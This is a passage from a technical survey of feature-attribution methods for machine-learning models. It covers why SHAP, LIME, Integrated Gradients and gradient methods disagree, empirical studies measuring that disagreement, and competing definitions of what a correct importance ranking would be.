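A surrogate that is accurate in one neighbourhood can be very inaccurate in another. The plain gradient gives a linear function that matches the model's value and slope at the input. If all three features rise by 10%, this function predicts 2.16, close to the model's 2.26. At the baseline it predicts −4.0, while the model gives 0. The function 0.7*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + 0.4*x*₃, whose weights are the SHAP scores, is exact at the baseline but predicts only 1.76 for the 10% rise.

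The "no free lunch" theorem of Han and colleagues, discussed earlier with LIME, puts a lower limit on such failures. However well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest loss is at least *d*, the smallest worst-case loss that any surrogate in *G* can achieve. The proof takes this second neighbourhood to be the straight line from *x*₀ to the input where the surrogate fits worst.

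For our model, *d* is at least 0.25 if we measure absolute error and restrict every feature to values between 0 and 1. When the third feature is 0, a linear function of the other two has the same total over (0, 0) and (1, 1) as over (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model's totals are 1.2 and 0.2, which differ by 1. The absolute errors at the four points must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more.

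The proof needs no assumptions about the type of model or data. It shows that no linear explanation can be accurate everywhere for a nonlinear model. This result concerns the size of the errors, so it doesn't show that two methods will rank the features of a particular prediction differently. In our example, on/off LIME gives quite different coefficients for wide and narrow kernels but ranks the features identically every time.

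### Model recovery

If no method is best everywhere, a user needs some other reason to prefer one. Han and colleagues propose a minimum standard called *model recovery*. If the model is simple enough to belong to *G*, the method should be able to return it. For a linear model, the method must return the model's weights under some setting of the noise.

When features are continuous, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient meet this standard. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues found exactly this split in an experiment with a linear regression that predicts life expectancy, as expected from the algebra.

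Integrated Gradients passes after a small change to its loss, which amounts to reporting average slopes without multiplying them by distance. A similar change helps the on/off methods with linear models, but not with every kind of model, because switching a feature between two values can miss how the output changes between them. For example, if the model is sin(*πx*) and the input is *x* = 1, the output is 0 whether the feature is on or off. The feature therefore scores 0, although the model's slope at the input is about −3.14.

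Their recommendations follow from the standard:

- For continuous features, use the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or the modified versions of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input.
- For on/off features, use LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion.
- For features with several separate values, such as a number of missed payments, design a new method, because none of the eight is suitable.

Taken literally, this means a lender should not use KernelSHAP to explain the effect of income or debt, which is one of its most common uses. That seems too strong, because the standard favours methods that return weights over methods that return contributions. For the earlier model of two investments, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero fails the test because it returns the contributions, $105,000 and $10,000. Yet these scores are accurate, and dividing each one by the amount invested gives the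 exact weights.

The standard also doesn't settle the disagreement we started with. Every feature in our example changes by 1, so the modified Integrated Gradients still gives (0.53, 0.67, 0.40), while the plain gradient gives (1.2, 2.0, 2.4). Both methods pass, but Integrated Gradients ranks the second feature first and the plain gradient ranks the third first. They can both pass and still disagree here because the standard only tests methods on linear models, where all the methods that pass return the same weights.

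Sarpong and Commey suggest that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Axioms can help a user choose when one method satisfies an axiom that the other breaks, as the plain gradient breaks completeness. They help less with SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which satisfy the same basic axioms. To choose between those two, a user would need a view on a more specific question, such as whether *x*₂ deserves more credit than *x*₁ for the term *x*₁*x*₂² because it is squared.

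The user also has to choose the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues say that, among the methods that suit the type of data, the choice depends on which alterations of the input matter in the situation. They offer no procedure for deciding this, and their perturbation experiment favoured different methods depending on how they altered the inputs. An applicant who can raise her income slightly and an auditor who compares her with a typical approved applicant need different neighbourhoods, even for the same score from the same model.

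## How often the methods disagree on real models

The exponents in the worked example guarantee that the three methods disagree, but a model trained on real data might contain nothing like them. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on models trained on data about criminal defendants and loan applicants, and on news stories and photographs. Some pairs of methods agreed almost perfectly and others hardly at all, and part of the difference came from how the team measured agreement.

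### What data scientists report

In an interview study of 25 data scientists, 21 (84%) had often run into disagreements between methods about the same prediction. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) attributes this figure to "a large practitioner study", but 25 people is a small sample. Even if they had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true share from about 65% to 95%.

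They weren't a random sample, either. Krishna and colleagues recruited them by emailing the explainable machine-learning groups of three American technology and finance companies. Nearly all of them routinely ran several methods on each prediction, whereas someone who runs only one will never see a disagreement.

The same team later surveyed 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews. Of the 19 practitioners who answered a question about disagreements, 14 (74%) said they saw them in their daily work. Three of the other five said they hadn't really paid attention to the issue.

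People who use several methods seem to encounter disagreement regularly. But someone who says they "often" see it might mean one prediction in three or one in fifty, so we need a way to measure how frequently it happens.

### Six measures of agreement

The interviewees said they compared the top features, their order and their signs. Sixteen also checked the relative order of features that interested them. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six measures.

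Suppose one method gives our rejected loan applicant the scores we started with, and a second method gives her different ones:

| Feature | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Debt | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Years in the job | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| Missed payments | 0.00 | +0.01 |

Both lists add up to −0.18. The next table compares them, using the top three features for the first four measures and all four features for the other two. The last column gives the average score of two random rankings, with random signs, when comparing the top five of a model's seven features.

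| Measure | What it counts | Our example | Random, top 5 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same rank | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same rank with the same sign | 0.00 | 0.07 |
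| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from −1 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The two lists have the same top three features, but they rank income and debt in opposite order and give years in the job opposite signs. Their score can therefore range from 0 to 1, depending on the measure of agreement.

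Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.50 or any of the other scores is below 0.75. These cut-offs are hard to interpret without the last column. Two sets of five features chosen from seven must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.60. A feature agreement of 0.75 is barely better than chance. A rank agreement of 0.70 is five times what chance would produce, but it still counts as non-trivial disagreement.

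### Defendants and loan applicants

Krishna and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a set of gradient-boosted trees on each of two datasets. The first, COMPAS, is named after a commercial tool that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It describes each defendant by seven features, including age, number of earlier crimes and length of stay in jail, and the models were trained to predict whether the tool rated the defendant as high or low risk. The second, German Credit, has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants.

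They explained the predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Gradient × Input, which makes 15 pairs of methods. The tree models have no useful gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain them. To limit sampling noise, they raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and settled on 2,000 for these two datasets. COMPAS has seven features, which form only 128 subsets, so KernelSHAP's disagreements on that dataset are unlikely to have come from too few samples.

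For the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the features one method ranked high tended to be the ones the other ranked low. This count doesn't show how often that happened, because a pair would be among the 14 even if its correlation was negative for only a handful of the 1,198 predictions the team explained.

On average across all the defendants, the methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures. Random rankings also score highest on those two measures, so we can learn little about the methods from this pattern.

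The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Pairs with one method from each group consistently disagreed more. This pattern held for both the logistic regression and the neural network.

In a logistic regression, the slope for each feature is its weight times a factor shared by all features. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad therefore rank features by weight, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline rank them by contribution, as in the investment example.

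A good part of the measured disagreement may come from comparing slopes with contributions. Two of the six methods return slopes, and the other four return something closer to contributions (if LIME uses bins or on/off features), so eight of the 15 pairs mix the two.

This doesn't explain the disagreements between SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, because none of their three pairs is among those eight. All but one of the 15 pairs had repeated negative correlations on COMPAS, so at least two of these three did. Different baselines could still account for some of those correlations.

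The results for German Credit were similar, with somewhat stronger disagreement on several measures.

### News stories and photographs

For text, Krishna and colleagues used a recurrent neural network that sorts news stories into four topics with 91% accuracy. They treated each word as a feature and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of the words in an average text. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1, meaning that fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same rank in both lists.

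Rank agreement is a very strict measure for long lists, so a score this low does not have to mean near-total disagreement. Suppose a second method moves the twelfth word of a 44-word text to the top and keeps the others in order. Ten of the top 11 words are still the same, and the rank correlation is 0.99, but rank agreement is zero because each of those ten words has moved down one place. The team also tried a softer version that gives partial credit for close ranks. It would score this example at 0.83, and on COMPAS it showed more agreement than the strict version.

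The methods still disagree on news text under a less strict measure. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.27, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.11. Gradient-based methods agreed more with one another. For example, the plain gradient and Gradient × Input shared 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% for random rankings.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, two versions of SHAP and attention-based explanations on language tasks in *Order in the Court*. They also found that, in most cases, none of the methods agreed. They mainly criticized the practice of judging one method by its rank correlation with another, concluding that this correlation does not measure the quality of an explanation.

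The highest and lowest agreement between methods both occurred on photographs. Krishna and colleagues explained an object-recognition network's predictions for 1,449 images, using LIME and KernelSHAP to score segments of each image and gradient-based methods to score individual pixels.

| Comparison | Features | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Image segments | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Pixels | 0.001 |

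Even on signed rank agreement, the strictest of the six measures, LIME and KernelSHAP scored 0.82.

The high agreement is less surprising because LIME and KernelSHAP fit similar regressions. The segments also came from existing maps that outline whole objects, so a typical photograph has few of them. With only two segments, LIME with a flat kernel gives exactly the Shapley values if it hides segments the same way KernelSHAP does. With so few segments, the two methods can't differ much, and their agreement doesn't show that either describes the network well.

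The last pair in the table again compares a slope with a contribution. Even for such a pair, a correlation of 0.001 is remarkably low, and other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly at the pixel level.

### Hospital records, film reviews and X-rays

More recent studies have mostly compared the methods by measures other than rank correlation. Fan and colleagues trained three neural networks to predict each of three patient outcomes: death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They scored each method by how much the predicted probability fell when they removed the features the method ranked high, and how little it fell when they removed those ranked low.

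Integrated Gradients scored better than LIME on all nine combinations of network and task, and better than KernelSHAP on seven. The methods' rankings must have differed, since identical rankings would have received identical scores, but the results don't show by how much. LIME scored worse than a random ranking on three of the nine. With only 200 samples per prediction, noise could explain some of LIME's poor scores.

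In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify short film reviews as positive or negative, then compared Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP on it. Integrated Gradients consistently highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". KernelSHAP also highlighted words that carried sentiment, but its scores were noisier and shifted with small changes to the background data or the input format.

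This is weak evidence. Kancharla judged the explanations mainly by inspection and gives no figures for agreement. Part of the contrast comes from the methods' design, since Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline has no sampling noise. The preference for words like "wonderful" depends on the assumption that the model relies on the words a person would choose.

Elangovan and Ting show that the choice of method can also change which model seems better. They trained three image networks to diagnose lung diseases from chest X-rays. To highlight a region of each X-ray at an early and a later stage of training, they used LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two related methods that make heat maps from a network's inner layers. They then measured how much the two regions overlapped, where 1 would mean that the region hadn't changed.

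| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 did under Grad-CAM++. All three networks were almost equally accurate, and the comparison used only the 2,430 X-rays that all of them classified correctly at both stages. The experiment covers only one dataset and doesn't include SHAP, LIME or Integrated Gradients, but it is a good reason to be careful with claims about a model that rest on a single attribution method.

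### What makes disagreement worse

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the methods may have disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS because German Credit's 20 features can be ordered in many more ways than COMPAS's seven. For rank agreement, part of this effect is arithmetic, because even random rankings agree less often when there are more features. Two random rankings agree on average on 14% of positions with seven features and 5% with 20.

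Rank correlation doesn't have this problem, because the correlation between random rankings averages zero whatever their length. The team used it to compare neural networks trained on four datasets with 7 to 128 features, and found no drastic change in disagreement except on the largest dataset, about gas concentrations. There, LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods. Sampling error, which tends to grow with the number of features, is a plausible cause.

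Nonlinearity seems to matter more, as the theory predicts. On both COMPAS and German Credit, the methods disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about the logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a complex model makes it harder for any method to find the true explanation, so different methods produce different false ones. The measurements also fit a simpler account suggested by the worked example, in which each method computes its own quantity correctly and those quantities differ more as the model becomes more nonlinear.

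Correlation between features should also make the methods disagree more. Suppose income and spending nearly always rise together. KernelSHAP and LIME change them separately, so they test the model on high earners who spend almost nothing. Integrated Gradients raises both together as it moves from the baseline to the applicant, and may never come near such a case. If the model behaves oddly there, only KernelSHAP and LIME will pick it up. The size of this effect can't be estimated from the comparisons above, because their datasets also differ in subject, size and other ways. One could measure it by adding a near-copy of one feature to a dataset, retraining the model and comparing the methods again.

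For the photographs, the correlation between methods was 0.90 on segments and almost zero on pixels. The coarser features may explain the higher agreement, but so may the choice of methods, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored only segments and the gradient-based methods scored only pixels. A fairer test would add up the Integrated Gradients pixel scores within each segment and compare the totals with the LIME and KernelSHAP scores. Summing would probably cancel some of the noise between neighbouring pixels, but it wouldn't remove any difference in baseline.

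A method's settings also affect its results. Kancharla found that KernelSHAP's results changed with its background data, and earlier examples showed LIME's coefficients changing sign with the width of its kernel. A figure such as 0.27 for LIME on news text therefore applies to one configuration, and the same methods could have agreed more or less about the same predictions with a different baseline or kernel.

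### How people choose between two explanations

In their survey, Krishna and colleagues also examined what people do when two explanations conflict. Of the 25 participants, 13 were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and 12 worked in industry. Each saw five pairs of bar charts. The charts in each pair showed how two different methods explained the COMPAS neural network's prediction for the same defendant.

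In 68% of the responses, participants said that the two charts mostly or completely disagreed. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper gives contradictory accounts of how the team picked the defendants. According to the main text, they chose cases with high disagreement, which would make 68% unsurprising. According to the appendix, they chose the defendant for whom each pair of methods had the *highest* rank correlation. If the appendix is right, most responses reported disagreement even in the cases where the methods agreed most by that measure.

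The participants' impressions matched the measurements. Everyone who saw the plain gradient next to SmoothGrad thought the two explanations agreed at least to some extent, and everyone who saw it next to Integrated Gradients thought the two disagreed.

When participants saw a disagreement, the team asked which explanation they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input 7.0%. These must be shares of the disagreements that involved each method, because participants answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. Industry participants chose KernelSHAP 80% of the time, and academics chose it 60%.

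Their reasons often had little to do with the charts. Among those who chose KernelSHAP, 36% said that SHAP was better for tabular data, 25% that they were more familiar with it, and 14% that it was a better algorithm overall. For Integrated Gradients, 86% of the reasons were that its paper was better, for example because it came later and improved on plain gradients. Across all the methods, about a third of the reasons appealed to intuition, such as a belief that the length of a defendant's stay in jail ought to matter. Choosing by intuition could mislead someone checking whether the model relies on something it shouldn't.

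One of the participants who answered "it depends" gave arguably the best reply. They would choose based on whether they wanted to compare the defendant with a baseline (a contribution) or to understand the model's local behaviour (a slope).

Finally, the team asked how participants resolved disagreements in their own work, and reported answers only from the 14 who had said they encountered them. Seven relied on rules of thumb or personal preference, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no clear way of deciding, and some of them hoped researchers would provide guidance. The other two said they would use a measure of faithfulness to compare the explanations. In their summary, Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups as 86% of the study's participants, but that figure is 12 of these 14 people, and 25 took part in the study.

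## What could count as the correct ranking

It is hard to decide which of two rankings is correct for two reasons. First, a network with millions of parameters may respond to its inputs in ways that nobody has worked out. Second, "importance" may have no definite meaning, even for someone who understands the model perfectly.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) calls the ground truth for real-world images "fundamentally ill-defined", mostly because of the first obstacle. A correct explanation has to reflect the internal logic of the trained network, and nobody knows that logic in advance. But knowing a model's logic isn't enough to determine the correct ranking. The formula *x*₁*x*₂² + 0.2*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₃⁶ is the whole model, and the three methods still ranked its features in three different orders. To say which order is correct, we would need a definition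 of importance, which we lack.

Researchers have proposed several. A small medical model, also completely known, shows how they differ. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure, and the size of the rise measures its severity. Blood pressure also rises by half a point with each year of age, but the disease itself is unrelated to age. A model can then recover the severity exactly:

severity = reading − 80 − 0.5 × age

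The average patient is 50 years old and has a reading of 125 and a severity of 20. Our patient is 80 and has a reading of 130, so her severity is 10. Which of the two inputs matters more for this output?

### The effect of changing an input

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of ground truth. One concerns the process that produced the data, and the other concerns what the model does, whether or not it has learned that process. They choose the second and define the importance of a part of the input as

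output for the full input − output with that part removed

This definition is appealing because it describes the model even when the model relies on something it shouldn't, which is what an auditor wants to find out. Anyone who can run the model can also check the answer.

For our patient, suppose removing an input means setting it to the average. Changing the reading from 130 to 125 lowers the output from 10 to 5. Changing the age from 80 to 50 raises the output from 10 to 25, so age has three times the effect. But if we raise each input by one unit instead, the reading changes the output by 1 and age by only 0.5. Both comparisons measure the effect of changing an input, so the definition is incomplete until someone specifies the change.

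Removing one input at a time can also miss inputs that substitute for each other. Suppose a lender approves anyone with enough income or enough collateral, and an applicant has both. She would still get the loan if only one were removed, so both score zero, even though she would be rejected if both were removed. The Shapley value avoids this by considering every subset of features, but that again raises the question of how to weight the subsets.

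The formula is also exactly what Occlusion computes. Adopting it as the ground truth makes Occlusion correct by definition and every other method wrong wherever it differs from Occlusion. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object to this kind of circularity, noting that the original LIME paper never defines which features LIME should highlight, so the algorithm serves as the definition of importance.

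### The role of a feature in the world

A doctor may care more about the disease than about the model, so she could call a feature important if changing it would change the patient's condition. Neither input is important by this standard, because high blood pressure is only a symptom in our example. A drug that lowers the reading by 5 points would lower the model's output by 5 but would not change the disease.

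People need this definition before they act on an explanation. Haufe and colleagues warn that attribution users often assume that changing an influential input will also change the real outcome. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a higher salary would raise her score, but this doesn't show that a higher salary would make her more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey likewise note that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference data, and that these associations have a causal meaning only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

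The information is hard to get, though. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that recommending effective changes generally requires complete knowledge of the causal relations between the variables, which observations alone cannot supply.

This definition can also produce a ranking that doesn't describe how the model works. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a set of X-rays in which every image of a tumour has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them will learn to look for the cross. The cross plays no part in causing tumours, so an explanation based on the real-world process would leave it out, even though a hospital would need to know that the network relies on it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar criticism of tests that compare attributions with a fixed set of "right" features. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the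 model relies on those features.

### Association with the outcome

Haufe and colleagues propose a weaker condition, the *statistical association property*. A method may give a feature a score significantly different from zero only if the feature is statistically associated with the target, the real outcome that the model predicts. The feature doesn't have to cause the outcome, so the condition allows such a score for the blood pressure reading but not for age, which is unrelated to the disease.

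The model still needs age as an input, because a blood pressure reading of 130 could result from either the disease or the patient's age. Age is a *suppressor variable*, which means it carries no information about the target by itself but improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Haufe and colleagues use blood pressure and age as an illustration, but the figures here are invented.

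With the average patient as the baseline, SHAP (with marginal values) and Integrated Gradients both assign +5 to the reading and −15 to age. Age ranks first, so a doctor could easily conclude that age is a strong predictor of the disease. Conditional Shapley values don't solve the problem. If both inputs follow normal distributions, and age and the disease contribute equally to the spread of readings, the scores are −3.75 for the reading and −6.25 for age, so age still ranks first.

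The problem also arises without exact cancellation. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the second feature is pure noise that correlates with the noise in the first. With the noise variances they plot (0.8 and 0.5) and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear model gives the two features weights of almost equal size. In their summary of earlier results, they list the plain gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP among the methods that give scores to suppressors.

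It is hard even to say whether the model "uses" age. If a clerk types 70 instead of 80 into the age field, the output rises by 5. But if the patient were really ten years younger, with the same disease, her reading would be 5 points lower and the output would stay at 10. Across real patients, the model's output is unrelated to age. Haufe and colleagues conclude that even a linear model has no single interpretation without knowledge of the data behind it.

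A hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute because the attribute helps predict performance, or to subtract the attribute's influence from a biased test score. An attribution can look the same in both cases, so an auditor checking for discrimination may be unable to tell which one applies.

The association property can mislead a developer who wants to delete unused inputs. She needs to know that the model depends on age, and a score of zero would suggest that it doesn't. The property also doesn't determine how to order the features, since a method that gives every feature a score of zero satisfies it.

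The property can also exclude features that are informative only in combination. Suppose a disease occurs when a person has exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant occurs independently in half the population. Knowing whether a person has one of the variants leaves the chance of disease at 50%, so the property requires a score of zero for both, although together they determine the disease. Haufe and colleagues themselves list discovering such genetic interactions as one purpose of explanations. Perfectly balanced cases like this should be rare in real data, but perfect suppressors should be rare too.

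It is unclear how much suppressors distort explanations in practice. Haufe and colleagues say suppressors are widespread, but an earlier paper, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), says their effect is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. Some methods do reject suppressors. One, called Pattern, relates each feature separately to the output of a fitted linear model, so age would score zero in our example.

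### What guarantees the prediction

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define importance through logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that the relevant features are also exactly those in some minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction.

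Their main example has four yes/no features and can be restated as a loan rule. A model sends an application for manual review if the applicant is new to the lender and exactly one of three warning signs is present. Our applicant is new and has no warning signs, so the model doesn't send her application for review. The absence of all three signs guarantees this, whether she is new or not. If we know only that some of the signs are absent, a review is still possible. The three warning signs are therefore relevant, and being new is irrelevant.

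If all 16 combinations of the features are equally likely, the Shapley values are 0.172 for being new and −0.120 for each warning sign, so being new ranks first even though it is irrelevant. This happens because 3 of the 16 combinations lead to a review, but among new applicants it is 3 of 8. Learning that she is new therefore doubles the chance of a review when nothing is known about the warning signs. The Shapley value includes this effect in its average, whereas logical relevance depends only on what guarantees the final result.

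One could defend the Shapley values by their positive and negative signs, since being new pushes towards a review and having no warning signs pushes against it. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that being new plays no part in changing the prediction either.

They then checked every non-constant yes/no function of four features. In 62% of the 65,534 functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. This figure overstates how common the conflict is, because each function has 16 inputs and one is enough for the function to be counted. The conflict occurred in about 10% of individual predictions, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in only 0.16%. These functions are also not a sample of the models that people train. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the conflict can occur with any number of features from four upwards.

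The obvious reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so a mismatch doesn't show that either is wrong. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* concludes that Shapley values needn't correlate with relevance, but this counts against them only if importance means relevance. The reply seems fair for the loan rule, because being new does make a review more likely on average.

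It is less comfortable with an example from Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*. A model has two yes/no features. Its output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is −0.5 if the second is 0 and 1.5 if the second is 1. The input is (1, 1), so the first feature alone guarantees the output of 1. With all combinations equally likely, the average outputs are:

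| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| First | 1 |
| Second | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Learning the first feature's value raises the average prediction by 0.25 if it is learned before the second feature's and lowers it by 0.25 if it is learned after. These effects cancel, so the first feature's Shapley value is 0, while the second's is 0.25. With the single baseline (0, 0), the values are 0.5 and 1, so the second feature still ranks higher. Yet few people who saw the model's rule would call the first feature unimportant for this prediction.

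In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values in explanations fundamentally flawed. The 2025 paper instead attributes the problem to the value function and proposes a new one. Theories of voting power suggest one possible function, which equals 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. With this function, the Shapley values for the two-feature model are 1 and 0. For the loan rule, they are ⅓ for each warning sign and 0 for being new. So this dispute, too, is now about the choice of value function, which Shapley's axioms don't specify.

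Logical relevance also depends on the user's choices. When the output is a number, almost any change in a feature alters it slightly, so Marques-Silva and colleagues let the user decide which outputs count as similar. For example, suppose each feature in the earlier formula, *x*₁*x*₂² + 0.2*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₃⁶, can vary between 0 and 1. The output at (1, 1, 1) is 1.6. If the output must stay at exactly 1.6, all three features are relevant and they tie. If outputs within 0.5 of 1.6 count as similar, the third feature, which LIME with very small noise ranked first, becomes irrelevant because it can change the output by at most 0.4.

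Relevance is also only a yes or a no, so it doesn't rank anything. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) studies how to turn it into a ranking for a related problem, deciding which facts in a database are responsible for the answer to a query. Suppose fact A guarantees the answer by itself, while fact B guarantees it together with any one of C, D and E. We can score the facts by dividing one point equally among the members of each minimal sufficient set, or by taking the Shapley value of a game that has value 1 when the answer is guaranteed.

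| Score | A | B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point shared within each minimal set | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| Shapley value of the 0-or-1 game | 0.55 | 0.30 | A |

*Shapley Revisited* proves that the first score is also a Shapley value, for a game that counts minimal sets. It finds no conceptual reason to think either score gives a better explanation. So even researchers who agree on which features are relevant can disagree on how to rank them.

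### What people would mark

Another approach is to have annotators mark the words of a film review or the region of an X-ray that justify the right answer, and to use these *human rationales* as the standard. If a radiologist marks the tumour and the attribution highlights the same tissue, the explanation looks correct.

This measures *plausibility*, meaning how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, not how faithfully it describes the model. In the example of X-rays with crosses, a radiologist would mark the tumour, so she would reject an attribution that correctly highlighted the cross and accept a false one that highlighted the tumour. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may also use real patterns that nobody has noticed yet, and an expert would reject an accurate account of them.

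People's judgements may also adapt to the explanations they see. Haufe and colleagues worry that an expert who repeatedly sees a suppressor highlighted will come to believe that it predicts the outcome. If she later annotates new cases, her rationales would confirm the mistake.

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do, instead of asking whether it looks right. Baer and colleagues did this with 200 participants and a simulated AI that sorted time series into two classes. In each series, they highlighted a part that overlapped the region that decided the class by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Because they had built both the data and the classifier, they knew the right region exactly, and the participants had no prior knowledge to rely on.

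Participants predicted the AI's decisions less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Human performance can therefore reveal a badly wrong explanation, but it seems too imprecise to decide whether income or debt should rank first when both belong near the top.

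Rationales are still useful for checking whether a model relies on the same evidence as an expert, but only if one already trusts the attribution.

### One patient under six definitions

For the patient with a reading of 130, the definitions give the following answers. The first two rows define the change to an input differently. The logical relevance row assumes that the output must stay exactly the same, and the last row is a guess about what a doctor would mark.

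| Definition of importance | Blood pressure | Age | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of setting the input to its average | 5 | 15 | Age |
| Effect of raising the input by one unit | 1 | 0.5 | Blood pressure |
| Effect on the disease itself | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Association with the disease | May have a score | Must be 0 | Blood pressure |
| Logical relevance | Relevant | Relevant | Tie |
| Human annotation | Marked | Not marked | Blood pressure |

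The model is a sum with no interactions, and its formula and the causal relations are both known. None of the rows contains an error, so more research into the model couldn't remove the conflict between them.

### One definition or many

Sarpong and Commey see a choice between explanations as a choice between axioms, and they say the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed. In their view, stating the assumptions turns a dispute that no evidence could settle into a modelling decision. This describes the table accurately, but it may not help a user much, because she still has to make the decision and may not know what a value function is.

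Others want a fixed standard. Marques-Silva and colleagues argue that explanations need rigour when decisions affect people, and that a score of zero for the only feature that determines the outcome is misleading, however openly one states the assumptions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues choose the effect of removing an input as the standard. A common standard would let researchers show that a method is wrong, rather than letting each method be right by its own definition. It would also limit abuse. Haufe and colleagues note that a company that has to justify a decision can exploit the disagreement between methods to give whatever explanation it likes. For example, if all six rows of the table are acceptable, a lender can compute them all and publish the most convenient one.

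However, the proposed standards conflict. For our patient, the removal standard ranks age first, while logical relevance gives a tie. Using either standard for every purpose would give some users a ranking that is correct by that standard but doesn't answer their question. The risk of abuse is a reason to make lenders choose their definition before they see the results, but that doesn't require everyone to choose the same one.

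In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Haufe and colleagues still take a position between the two. They want several formal definitions of correctness, each for a stated purpose. A regulator may ask whether a protected attribute unduly affects hiring, a physician whether a model relies on features without biological relevance, and a developer which inputs she can delete. No single explanation can answer all three. For the blood pressure model, the developer should keep both inputs, while the physician should learn that age carries no information about the disease. Under their proposal, researchers would first find out what users need to know, then state it as a formal problem, and only then design and test a method.

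This seems the most defensible of the three positions, because it explains why the rows of the table differ and still allows an attribution to be wrong. But no formal test can show that a formal definition captures what the users wanted. Haufe and colleagues partly acknowledge this gap, and so recommend seeking consensus among people from different disciplines.

A stated purpose can also be too vague to determine a ranking. The request "Explain why this applicant scored lower than a typical approved applicant" fixes the baseline but not how to divide an effect that two features produce together, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide such effects differently. We can remove this ambiguity by asking which single input would change the output most if we set it to the average. For our patient, the correct answer is age. But we can answer a question this precise by running the model on the two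 altered inputs, without an attribution method.

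## Tests that stand in for ground truth

When there is no correct answer to compare attributions with, some researchers score them by changing the inputs and rerunning the model. If a method ranks income first, changing income should move the prediction more than changing any other feature. Other researchers create synthetic data or models in which they know which features matter. These tests have exposed some bad explanations, but they are less useful for choosing between SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. The tester has to decide how to remove a feature or how far to change it, and the methods disagree partly because they make those decisions differently.

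### Deletion and insertion

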